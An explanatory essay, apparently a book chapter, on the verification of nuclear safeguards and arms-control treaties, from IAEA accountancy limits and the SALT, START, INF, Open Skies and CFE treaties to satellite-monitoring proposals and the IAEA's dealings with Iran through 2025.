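Defenders of the IAEA usually argue that governments never gave it the legal authority to search for hidden plants. Rometsch's memory of the 1970 negotiations supports this, as does the American reply to Richter that it was unreasonable for inspectors to roam a country looking for undeclared facilities.

The text of the model agreement gives the defence less support. It covers all nuclear material in peaceful use, whether or not the state has declared it. Myron Kratzer, an American nuclear expert, later asked, "What was it about the word 'all' that people didn't get?" If the IAEA considered a state's information inadequate, it could ask for a special inspection, which might include places outside the normal list. The Board could report a state if it found that the IAEA could not verify that no material had been diverted.

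The American reply also weakens the defence. It described the IAEA's existing rights, including special inspections, as extensive and adequate. Supporters of the IAEA could not easily call those rights adequate in 1981 and then blame the failure in Iraq on a lack of rights.

But inspectors could make little use of their right to visit suspicious sites if they didn't know where those sites were. Without intelligence, the IAEA would have had trouble justifying a request to see Tarmiya, and Findlay reports that its staff expected states to object to special inspections. The governments that had written this authority discouraged its use and withheld the information needed to use it. This defence explains the IAEA's caution at Tarmiya better than it explains why the agency's legal office assumed that undeclared material was outside the agency's responsibility. Governments negotiated the additional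 protocol in response to the discoveries in Iraq.

### When a plant outgrows its accounts

Even when a state declares everything, its accounts become less useful as plants get bigger. Most of the IAEA's early experience was with power reactors, according to an IAEA overview of its procedures. Inspectors can count a reactor's fuel assemblies one by one. But a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, handles the plutonium as liquid and powder. Inspectors have to measure it, and every measurement has some error.

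Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined the problem in a 1990 paper, *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* calls the paper seminal. Take the earlier example of a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and treat its 80 kg of uncertainty as the standard error of the annual balance. (The 1% behind this figure is a round number for illustration, and real plants may do better or worse.)

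With an error this large, some plutonium will often seem to be missing when nobody has taken any. Inspectors therefore need an alarm level. To keep false alarms to 5%, they set it 1.65 standard errors above zero:

1.65 × 80 kg = 132 kg

If someone really took 132 kg, the alarm would sound only half the time, because the error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95% chance of detection, the real loss has to be another 1.65 standard errors higher:

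132 kg + 132 kg = 264 kg

That is 33 significant quantities. The same method gives these results for smaller plants:

| Plutonium handled per year | Standard error at 1% | Loss detected 95% of the time | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 kg | 2.4 kg | 8 kg | 95% |
| 1,000 kg | 10 kg | 33 kg | 20% |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 264 kg | 6% |

In the largest plant, the alarm sounds 5% of the time when nothing is missing and 6% of the time when 8 kg of plutonium, enough for a bomb, is missing. Inspectors would have to cut the standard error to about 0.03% of the plutonium passing through the plant to detect that amount reliably.

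Taking stock every month would make a sudden theft easier to detect. Monthly throughput is about 667 kg, so the standard error falls to 6.7 kg and the reliably detectable loss to 22 kg, ignoring errors in measuring what is still inside the plant. But 22 kg is still almost three significant quantities. A 5% false-alarm rate each month would also produce at least one false alarm in nearly half of all years, if the monthly errors are independent. If they aren't, for example because an instrument is badly calibrated, they add up over the year, and the full 80 kg of uncertainty would still help hide small monthly thefts.

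Large discrepancies also occur in practice. According to the anti-nuclear group WISE, 70 kg of plutonium, almost nine significant quantities, was unaccounted for at one Japanese plant. Officials had known of the problem since 1988, but insisted that they knew where the plutonium was and that IAEA inspectors had verified the residues during a routine visit. Such a discrepancy can persist for years while operators and critics argue about it, and it does not prove theft.

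Defenders of safeguards reply that inspectors don't rely on the accounts alone. Plutonium has to leave the building somehow, and cameras, seals and radiation detectors at the exits may catch someone carrying out 8 kg even if the annual balance never would. This is a good reply, and the model agreement always intended the methods to work together. Suppose the exit controls have an 80% chance of catching a theft. If the accounts catch 6% independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

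1 − (0.20 × 0.94) = 0.81

So the accounts add only one percentage point, although the model treats them as fundamental and the cameras as complementary. However, Richter noted that cameras at a research reactor would show when someone moved material but not what it was. The IAEA Bulletin (1990) warned that automation, which reduces workers' exposure to radiation, may also make material harder for inspectors to reach. If a camera fails at a small plant, inspectors can remeasure the plutonium to see whether any is missing, but at an 8,000 kg plant, remeasuring would not show whether 8 kg had left while the camera was off.

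## Weapons that outgrew the counting rules: US, Soviet and European treaties, 1972 to 2026

Missile treaties had a similar problem to nuclear accountancy, which became less useful as plants grew. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit launchers for long-range missiles. Engineers were already putting several warheads on one missile, so each launcher could do far more damage while the official count stayed the same. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that counted the warheads actually on their missiles, did not take effect until 2011. It expired in February 2026 with no successor.

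### Counting what satellites could see

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences, and SALT I barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build new launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). These launchers were usually underground silos at the time. Neither side sent inspectors. Both relied entirely on national technical means, according to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026).

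Launchers were sensible to count because missiles, submarines and bombers are large, and by the late 1960s both countries had satellites that could find and track them (Anderson and McDonald, *Deter and Downsize*, 2017). Warheads are much smaller and sit under the missile's nose cone. To count them, inspectors would have had to look inside the other side's missiles, which neither government was likely to accept at the time.

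Launcher counts became misleading because of multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that separate from one missile and fly to different targets. The United States began deploying them in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed a few years later. A country with 1,000 launchers has 1,000 warheads if each missile carries one, and 10,000 if each carries ten. Satellite images show the same 1,000 silos in both cases. During the 1970s both sides added thousands of warheads while their launcher numbers changed much less.

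SALT I left out MIRVs partly for political reasons. The negotiators knew about the technology in 1972, but the Americans were ahead in it and were reluctant to give up their lead.

### Counting missiles by type

SALT II, which the two sides signed in 1979, set limits within limits:

| What counted | Maximum for each side |
|---|---|
| All long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981 |
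| Launchers of missiles with MIRVs, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
| Launchers of missiles with MIRVs | 1,200 |
| Launchers of land-based missiles with MIRVs | 820 |

Satellites still could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so negotiators counted by type. Once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. The rule for launchers was similar. At two Soviet bases, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, missiles with one warhead and missiles with several stood in silos that looked alike, and the Soviet Union agreed to count all these silos as holding MIRVs.

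SALT II also barred each side from putting more warheads on an existing type of ICBM than it had already tested on that type. This made flight tests important evidence. A missile under test radios measurements (telemetry) to its engineers, and the other side could listen in to work out how many warheads it released. Each side could encrypt telemetry unless this impeded verification. But the country running the test decided what to encrypt, and the other side could hardly prove that an unreadable signal contained something it needed. The United States later accused the Soviet Union of encrypting more than the treaty allowed.

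The US Senate never ratified SALT II, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Both countries said they would observe the treaty anyway, and more or less did until 1986.

### Letting inspectors count

START I, which came into force in 1994, limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Its inspection protocol ran to 74 pages. The two sides regularly exchanged data on every item the treaty limited, and inspectors checked samples at short notice. Inspectors also watched the exits of missile plants and confirmed that each side had destroyed the items it reported destroying. Mobile missiles carried unique serial numbers. Ifft writes that these worked so well that New START extended them to all ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers. Both sides also had to stop encrypting most telemetry and hand over recordings of their tests.

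START I still counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same fixed number of warheads. This method, called attribution, can give a total far from the real one. Suppose a country has 100 missiles that can carry ten warheads each, but has loaded only four on each. Attribution at full capacity gives 1,000 warheads, while the real number is 400.

Under New START, each side declared how many warheads were on each missile. Inspectors at a base chose a missile, and the host either exposed its front section in the silo or took that section to another building. Covers hid the design of the warheads, so inspectors counted the bumps. But Russian inspectors complained that the hard covers on American Trident missiles could conceal more than the eight warheads allowed.

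Each side could make up to ten such "Type One" inspections a year, at bases with deployed weapons, and up to eight elsewhere. If an inspector checks one randomly chosen missile on each of ten visits, the chance of finding at least one overloaded missile is

1 − (1 − f)^10

where f is the share of missiles that secretly carry extra warheads. The chance is 98% if a third of the missiles are overloaded, 65% if a tenth are, and only 10% if one in a hundred is. (In practice some visits were to bomber bases, which lowers these figures.) Ten inspections a year could therefore deter large-scale cheating, but a few extra warheads would probably go unnoticed.

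The treaty also left many weapons uncounted. It counted each bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Inspectors could not enter warhead storage sites, and the treaty did not cover short-range nuclear weapons. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) estimates that Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 of these. It also says that a host had an hour to lock down a base after the other side announced an inspection, which was often long enough for Russia to drive its mobile launchers away.

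New START's warhead count was more accurate than attribution, but it depended more on inspectors. Attribution still works if inspectors have to leave, because satellites can often identify a missile's type. Satellites cannot easily check how many warheads are under a closed nose cone.

### What the commissions could settle

Each treaty's standing commission could clarify facts and change procedures, but it could not rule against either government.

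The ABM Treaty's commission faced its hardest case in the 1980s, after American intelligence found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outward, because a radar in the interior might guide a national missile defence. Podvig and Woolf write that the Soviet Union apparently chose the site for convenience. The Soviet Union told the Americans that the radar was for tracking objects in space, a use the treaty permitted.

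The United States raised the matter in the commission in 1983 and made it public soon afterwards. In 1987 the Soviet Union let three members of Congress visit the radar. They largely agreed that it would be no good for managing a missile defence, but doubted that it could track satellites well. Its position clearly broke the treaty. Soviet representatives in the commission eventually conceded that the radar was poorly suited to tracking objects in space. The Soviet side also complained, with some technical justification but no success, about new American radars in Greenland and Britain.

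In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar. American officials had reportedly warned that they would struggle to conclude START and get it through the Senate while the dispute lasted, and Gorbachev wanted the treaty. The commission had helped by giving both sides a shared set of facts, but agreeing on a remedy took six years and a larger bargain.

START I's commission settled the question of the RS-24, the Russian missile with the red box, much faster. Russia was retiring its old multiple-warhead missiles, and the only ICBM it was still producing had carried a single warhead. The United States chose not to object to this workaround to the ban on adding warheads, and the commission agreed on the red box in December 2007, the year the RS-24 was first tested.

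Podvig and Woolf think the RS-24 could have counted as a militarily significant violation, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it otherwise could not have. The Krasnoyarsk radar had little military value but caused a much bigger dispute. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration wanted evidence of Soviet cheating, partly to defend its own missile defence programme, which conflicted with the ABM Treaty. In 2007 both governments wanted to avoid a quarrel. The commission could therefore produce a solution when both sides wanted one, but a quick solution did not mean the treaty's limits still held.

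### The INF Treaty and the 9M729

The INF Treaty, which came into force in 1988, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear and conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. It did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspections ended as scheduled in 2001, and after that each government had only its own satellites and intelligence to check compliance.

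In 2013 American diplomats privately told Russia that they suspected a violation. The following year the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, but it did not name the missile, the Novator 9M729, until late 2017. In November 2018 Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, described the alleged violation in public. Podvig and Woolf set out the American case, which combined two kinds of test:

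1. Russia launched a missile from a fixed launcher on land and flew it more than 500 km. The treaty permitted such a test if the missile was for use on ships or aircraft.
2. Russia launched a missile from a mobile launcher on land and flew it less than 500 km. This was also legal, provided that the missile could not fly farther.

If both tests used the same type of missile, Russia had a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile ground launcher, even though it had never flown it that far from one. Neither test alone was proof of a violation, so the case depended on showing that the two missiles were identical.

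Russia denied the charge. It said it had never tested a ground-launched cruise missile to a banned range, and apparently insisted that the missile on the fixed launcher was not the 9M729. In January 2019 it showed foreign officers and journalists what it said was the 9M729's launch canister, and gave the missile's maximum range as 480 km. Seeing the canister could not establish whether the missile's range was banned, because a cruise missile's range depends on its fuel, its engine and how it flies.

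Podvig and Woolf think the United States had convincing evidence that the missiles were the same. It shared the evidence with some NATO allies, who supported the finding, but not with Russia or the public. Outsiders therefore have good reason to take the accusation seriously but cannot check it.

The treaty's commission did not formally meet on the dispute until late 2016, about three years after the Americans first raised it. Mayhew and colleagues argue that governments should use these commissions early and in confidence, because positions harden once a dispute is public. An early meeting might have helped here, but the Obama administration apparently wanted Russia to admit a violation before discussing how to correct it. Russia said it didn't know what it was accused of doing.

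Russia, in turn, argued that American armed drones and the target missiles used in missile defence tests fell within the ban. It also objected to land-based launchers for missile defence interceptors in Europe, because the US Navy used the same model, the MK-41, to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States rejected all three complaints, but the drone complaint in particular shows how a definition from 1987 could cover, or seem to cover, weapons its negotiators had not had in mind.

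The United States gave notice of withdrawal from the INF Treaty on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended six months later. Technology had made the dispute harder to resolve, but the treaty had exempted missiles launched from ships and aircraft from the start. The two governments had also agreed to stop inspections in 2001, and by 2018 neither was prepared to do much to save the treaty.

### Open Skies and the CFE Treaty

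Old technology caused more obvious trouble for two European treaties. The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, let members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's territory. Any member could obtain the pictures, so a small country without satellites could see the same evidence as the United States. Officers from both sides were on each flight and followed agreed procedures for handling the film, which made it hard to alter a picture unnoticed.

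The Open Skies Treaty limited photographs to a resolution of about 30 cm, so that observers could recognise a tank without learning too much about it. With film, inspectors could establish the height at which a camera produced that resolution. Digital cameras needed new tests, because software can sharpen an image after the flight and files are easy to copy or change. Members had to agree on these tests and then certify each new aircraft and sensor together. Certification could become political, as in September 2018, when the United States refused to certify Russia's digital-camera aircraft, the Tu-214ON, then reversed its decision within weeks.

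Meanwhile, commercial satellites caught up in resolution. Companies now sell 30 cm images, and Morić and Korda report that two companies offer software-enhanced images that the companies describe as equivalent to 15 cm. Critics in Washington could therefore argue that the ageing American observation aircraft were no longer worth replacing. Supporters replied that aircraft could fly under cloud, and that allies trusted pictures they had helped to take.

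The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, saying that Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia's breakaway regions and had refused to allow a flight over a military exercise. Russia left in December 2021. Satellites had made the treaty less valuable to the United States, but the flights still worked, and other members continued them.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. It allowed NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact up to 20,000 tanks each. Members destroyed or converted more than 50,000 pieces of equipment, and inspectors visited bases to compare the equipment there with members' declarations.

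The two-bloc structure of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe became outdated first. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, and several of its members later joined NATO, so equal limits for two blocs made little sense. In 1999 the treaty's members signed an adapted version with a separate limit for each country. Russia ratified it, but NATO members refused to do so until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, and the adapted treaty never came into force.

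The equipment categories became outdated more slowly. For instance, a vehicle counted as a tank only if it weighed at least 16.5 tonnes and carried a gun of at least 75 mm. It was debatable whether a large armed drone counted as a combat aircraft, and the categories negotiated in 1990 did not cover small drones that can destroy a tank. A country could have acquired thousands of these small drones while staying within all five limits. But Russia suspended its participation in 2007, years before small drones became important in European warfare. It withdrew in November 2023, and NATO's members suspended the treaty in response.

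The adapted treaty, which never came into force, would have replaced the limits for two blocs but kept the five categories of weapons. Its inspectors would still have counted the same types of equipment, such as tanks.

### How New START ended

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted attempts to restart them, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, accusing the United States of trying to get into Russia's nuclear facilities while seeking its strategic defeat. The United States then cut back its own cooperation.

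Putin's complaint had some basis in the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Ukraine, which the United States was arming, had attacked Russian bomber bases two months earlier, so Russia had an obvious reason to fear that information about those bases would help an enemy. That does not make the suspension lawful, and the United States said it was unlawful. New START's methods still worked, but Russia refused to let inspectors use them.

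In September 2025 Putin offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an agreement, and the two countries had already used its one permitted extension in 2021. Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the newspaper that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in new initiatives. By 20 October, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*, the Kremlin was calling for urgent talks that would also take account of British and French weapons.

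On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has little reason to accept limits soon. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the American and Russian arsenals at more than 5,000 each.

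The treaties that ended after 2018 were lost mainly for political reasons, and better instruments would probably not have saved any of them. New START's inspections were adequate when Russia stopped them, Open Skies flights could use digital cameras, and a revised CFE Treaty was awaiting ratification. A reliable way to identify the 9M729 missile might have clarified the INF dispute, but both governments would still have had to accept the result. Technology did contribute by giving governments satellites and drones, which left them less reason to defend the older European treaties. It weakened verification most clearly in the 1970s, when MIRVs made launcher counts misleading, but the two sides eventually fixed that problem.

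### Monitoring without inspectors

In a report that the Federation of American Scientists published three months before New START expired, Morić and Korda propose that the United States and Russia keep the treaty's limits and check them by satellite. Under their method, which they call "cooperative technical means", each country would have to help the other's satellites, whereas national technical means only require it not to interfere with them.

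The two sides would resume exchanging data and notifications. Either side could then ask the other to open a particular missile silo while a satellite passed overhead. Bombers and mobile launchers would carry codes large enough for a satellite to read. To verify warhead numbers, the inspected side would remove the nose cone from a selected missile and leave the re-entry vehicles exposed until the satellite had passed.

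The plan is strongest on launchers, because large-scale silo construction would be very hard to hide. Digging a silo for an American Minuteman missile produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. In two months of 2021, private analysts using satellite images found hundreds of new silos in northern China.

It is harder to tell whether a silo contains a missile. Commercial images may not be sharp enough, although the best government satellites can see objects of about 10 cm. Satellites might instead see a crew loading the missile, which took about 12 hours for one large Russian type, according to an estimate from 2000. If a satellite passes once a day and the crew starts at a random time, the chance of seeing the work is 50%. But orbits are predictable, so the crew can start just after a pass and finish before the next one, which cuts the chance to zero. Satellites would have to pass at least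 every 12 hours to be sure of seeing the work. Radar satellites help because they work at night and through cloud.

Satellite verification is weakest for warheads. A satellite could count exposed re-entry vehicles but could not tell a nuclear warhead from a decoy. Morić and Korda point out that the count would still give a maximum for the missile on display. As an alternative, they suggest attributing a fixed number of warheads to each missile, which would bring back the old difficulty with attribution. For example, a country might have 400 missiles that can each carry three warheads but carry only one. If each missile counted as three, the total would be 1,200 instead of 400, and the two sides would have to raise the limit or scrap missiles. If each counted as one, the country could add up to 800 warheads without changing the official count.

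To monitor stored warheads, the proposal relies on radar that can detect disturbed ground. Hosts might cover access roads with compacted sand or lay heavy chains across them, so that a truck would leave a visible trace. They could also put concrete blocks in front of bunkers to make removing a weapon slower and easier to notice. Morić and Korda accept that a country might still move a few weapons unseen.

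They compare the plan with New START less carefully. They write that it could provide the same degree of transparency as inspections, but also that it would at first be less likely to detect violations. The second claim is better supported. They cite an American assessment from January 2025 as evidence that remote monitoring works. It found with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits. This is encouraging, since inspectors had been absent for almost five years, but it doesn't show that satellites would have caught a violation, and "large-scale" leaves room for smaller excesses.

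The plan may also face more political resistance than Morić and Korda expect. They expect little because no foreign inspectors would enter a base. But in June 2025 Ukrainian drones hit Russian bombers parked in the open at several air bases, which gives Russia a reason to hide its aircraft instead of marking and displaying them. Russia also stopped sharing New START data in 2023, and the plan cannot work without data.

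Even so, satellite monitoring would be better than the limit with no agreed checks that Putin offered in 2025. It could warn each side of a large build-up in launchers and give both governments some practice in cooperating again. But it would be a poor basis for cutting warheads to low numbers, because a few dozen hidden weapons would then matter more.

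## Repairs to nuclear safeguards and their test in Iran, 1991 to 2026

After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA began looking for undeclared nuclear activities. It could introduce some new methods on its own authority, and inspectors were using them within a few years. Other repairs needed each state's consent, which some governments have still not given. Iran accepted most of these repairs at different times and later withdrew from them, so its case tests how well they hold when a government changes its mind.

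### What the IAEA could change by itself

In 1993 the IAEA started Programme 93+2, a review named for the two years staff had to propose improvements before a 1995 conference on the future of the NPT. They divided their proposals by legal authority. Part 1 covered measures that existing agreements permitted, and the Board of Governors allowed it to proceed in June 1995. Part 2 covered measures that required states to grant the IAEA new rights.

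The most useful method in Part 1 was environmental sampling, which works because enrichment plants leak minute amounts of uranium. Centrifuges process uranium as a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Any gas that escapes reacts with moisture in the air to form solid particles, many about a thousandth of a millimetre across, which settle on floors, pipes and ledges. An inspector wipes a surface with a clean cotton cloth, seals it in bags and sends it to a laboratory. To find the particles worth examining, technicians there can expose them to neutrons, which split uranium-235 atoms into fragments that leave tracks in a plastic film. A mass spectrometer then sorts one particle's atoms by weight to measure the share of uranium-235.

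A particle of that size holds roughly 6.5 billion uranium atoms. In natural uranium, about 47 million of them are uranium-235. At 60% enrichment the number is about 3.9 billion, so a laboratory can easily tell the two apart. But it has to test particles one at a time. Suppose a cloth picks up 1,000 particles of equal size, 999 of natural uranium and one enriched to 60%. The average is

(999 × 0.72% + 60%) ÷ 1,000 = 0.78%

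This is so close to the natural 0.72% that a test of the whole cloth could miss the enriched particle.

A uranium particle's enrichment level does not show where it was enriched. In 2003 inspectors found highly enriched particles in Iran, and Iran said they had come from abroad on second-hand centrifuge parts. Two years later the IAEA concluded that the evidence, on balance, supported this explanation for most of the particles.

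The IAEA did not need a state's consent to use satellite imagery either. Commercial images became sharp enough to be useful around 2000, and the agency soon had its own analysts comparing them with states' declarations.

The IAEA also went from judging each facility separately to considering the country as a whole, an approach called state-level evaluation. Its analysts list the routes by which a country could obtain material for a bomb, estimate how long each would take, and direct inspections to the steps that would be hardest to hide. They can use trade records, scientific papers and intelligence from other governments, which the IAEA had once kept out of its safeguards decisions. Russia led objections to this approach between 2012 and 2014, partly because information from unfriendly governments might influence the results. Iran now makes a similar complaint.

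### What each state had to accept

The 1997 Additional Protocol contains the new rights from Part 2. A state that accepts it must report its uranium mines, its workshops that make centrifuge parts, its fuel-cycle research (even if no nuclear material is involved) and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and take swipe samples. The IAEA calls this "complementary access". Inspectors also get visas valid for at least a year, which removes one of the delays that Richter described in 1981.

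The protocol led South Korea to disclose uranium enrichment that the old system had missed for four years. South Korea's protocol came into force in February 2004, and that August, while preparing its declarations, the country admitted that scientists had secretly enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. They had made only about 0.2 g, with an average enrichment of 10%, but some of it had reached 77%.

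The protocol's weakness is that states can refuse it. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt have long declined to sign. Iran signed in December 2003 but never brought its protocol into force. It applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021.

States also had to agree to report new plants earlier. The original rule, Code 3.1, normally required a state to supply a plant's design no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In February 1992 the Board asked states to send the design as soon as they decided to build. Iran did not agree until 2003, after dissidents had exposed its Natanz enrichment plant, so it could build much of the plant without telling the IAEA. It went back to the old rule in 2007, resumed the new one under the 2015 nuclear deal, and stopped applying it again in 2021. Iran is now the only state with a comprehensive agreement and significant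 nuclear activities that does not apply the new rule, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026).

Small quantities protocols left another gap. The IAEA had offered them since the 1970s to states with little or no nuclear material. They suspended most reporting and inspection duties, so the IAEA could hardly check whether a state still qualified. In September 2005 the Board adopted a stricter version, which restored the right to inspect and required an initial report on nuclear material. The change applied to states with the old version only if they agreed to it. Saudi Arabia had obtained the old version just before the Board acted, and did not give it up until the end of 2024.

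| Repair | Year | Who had to agree | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early design information | 1992 | Board, then each state | Every state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive agreement, except Iran |
| Sampling where inspectors already had access | 1995 | Board | All inspected states |
| Additional Protocol | 1997 | Board, then each state | 137 states with comprehensive agreements in 2024 |
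| Commercial satellite imagery | About 2001 | IAEA only | All states |
| State-level evaluation | From the late 1990s | IAEA, with Board support | All states with safeguards agreements |
| Stricter small quantities protocol | 2005 | Board, then each state | Roughly 20 states still had the old version in the mid-2020s |

The protocol's update lag was six years if the repair ended with the model text, but the gap remains for any state that never accepts the protocol.

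### Why special inspections fell out of use

Even without a protocol, the IAEA could demand special inspections of undeclared sites. The Board reaffirmed this right in February 1992, and North Korea tested it within a year.

North Korea had declared that it extracted about 90 g of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear centre, and the composition of the plutonium indicated several operations over three years. American satellite photographs also showed two undeclared sites that appeared to store waste from this work. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT.

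The Board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, but China opposed sanctions. In 1994 the United States negotiated a freeze on North Korea's plutonium programme that postponed the inspection until a later stage, which never came. The freeze was probably more useful than inspecting the waste sites, since it stopped production for eight years. But it also meant that a government had refused a special inspection and then received a better offer.

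The IAEA has never carried out a special inspection against a government's wishes, though Romania requested and received one in 1992. Demanding a special inspection amounts to a public accusation, and a refusal starts a crisis that the IAEA cannot resolve. Its leaders had reason to avoid this, especially after complementary access gave them a less confrontational way to visit sites. Syria stopped inspectors from returning to a site that Israel had bombed in 2007. The IAEA pressed for access for years but did not demand a special inspection, even though Syria had no Additional Protocol and complementary access was therefore unavailable.

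Complementary access depends on cooperation too. For months in 2020, Iran refused to open two suspicious locations, then agreed on 26 August. According to Crisis Group, inspectors visited one of them and took swipe samples under the Additional Protocol, and Grossi, the IAEA's current director general, told the Board that they would visit the other later in September. Six months later, Iran stopped applying the protocol.

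### What smaller plants do to detection

All these methods work better against large plants than small ones. Iraq's electromagnetic separators needed large buildings and a great deal of electricity. Gaseous diffusion, which the United States used for decades, takes about 2,400 kWh per unit of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort, while modern centrifuges take about 50 kWh. The gas inside centrifuges is also below atmospheric pressure, so a leak mostly draws air in and releases little uranium.

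A plant with 174 centrifuges, each doing five units of separative work a year, would do 870 units a year. At 50 kWh per unit, it would draw about 5 kW on average, roughly as much as two electric kettles. The next table shows how long it would take to make weapons-grade uranium (enriched to 90%) containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

| Starting material | Separative work (units) | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
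| Natural uranium | 5,400 | About 6 years |
| Uranium enriched to 5% | 1,200 | About 17 months |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | 60 | Under 4 weeks |

(These are idealised figures. They assume that the leftover uranium contains 0.3%, 0.7% and 20% uranium-235 respectively, and they ignore start-up time and losses.)

Inspectors would have years to find the plant if it started with natural uranium, but less than a month if it started with uranium enriched to 60%, and satellite images might show only an ordinary building. Knowing where the 60% material is therefore matters more than searching for the plant.

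Lasers could shrink an enrichment plant further. They can be tuned to affect uranium-235 and leave uranium-238 almost untouched, so one pass may separate far more than one centrifuge can. South Korea's experiments reached 77% enrichment with laboratory equipment. But making kilograms is much harder than making milligrams, and companies have spent decades trying to commercialize laser enrichment. Nobody has yet found a secret laser plant that could produce enough enriched uranium for a weapon.

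Inspectors have responded to small plants by tracking the parts and material the plants need. A secret centrifuge plant needs rotors, and it needs uranium from a mine or an existing stock. If inspectors know how many rotors a country has made and where each one went, they can tell when rotors are missing and suspect that the country may have a plant no satellite has found. The 2015 deal with Iran relied on this method.

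### Iran from the 2015 deal to 2025

Under the deal with six world powers, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg, in return for relief from sanctions. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA gained access well beyond what the protocol provided. Inspectors could enter Natanz daily. Instruments on the pipes there measured enrichment continuously, and cameras watched the workshops that made centrifuge rotors. The IAEA also monitored uranium from the mills onwards, and disputes over access to suspicious sites had to be resolved within 24 days.

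The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits the next year. On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped allowing the deal's extra monitoring, reporting new plants early, and applying the Additional Protocol. Under a temporary arrangement, the workshop cameras kept recording, but Iran held the recordings. It promised to release them only if sanctions ended, and it never released them.

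In June 2022 the Board criticised Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran responded by removing 27 cameras that it had accepted under the deal. After that, the IAEA could not work out how many centrifuge parts the workshops had made, and even the old recordings would have left a gap after June 2022.

In September 2023 Iran withdrew permission for several IAEA inspectors to work there. According to Grossi, they included about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. Iran's agreement allowed this, but the IAEA objected that so many withdrawals at once impeded its work. Iran had still not reversed the withdrawals by June 2024, according to UN News' *Iran's uranium stockpile grows following three years of denied access* (2024).

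Ordinary safeguards continued to work at Iran's declared plants. In January 2023, swipe samples from the underground Fordow plant contained uranium particles enriched to 83.7%, well above the 60% Iran had declared. Iran attributed them to unintended fluctuations. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian sites almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They could measure the declared uranium well, but they could no longer rule out a secret plant supplied with uncounted centrifuges.

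### Two wars and a referral

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance because it had not cooperated fully since 2019 over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

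In Cairo on 9 September 2025, Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister agreed on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities, including the bombed ones. Inspectors returned to undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power plant and the Tehran research reactor, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. But UN sanctions returned later that month at European governments' request, and Iran stopped carrying out the agreement, then formally ended it on 20 November after another critical Board resolution.

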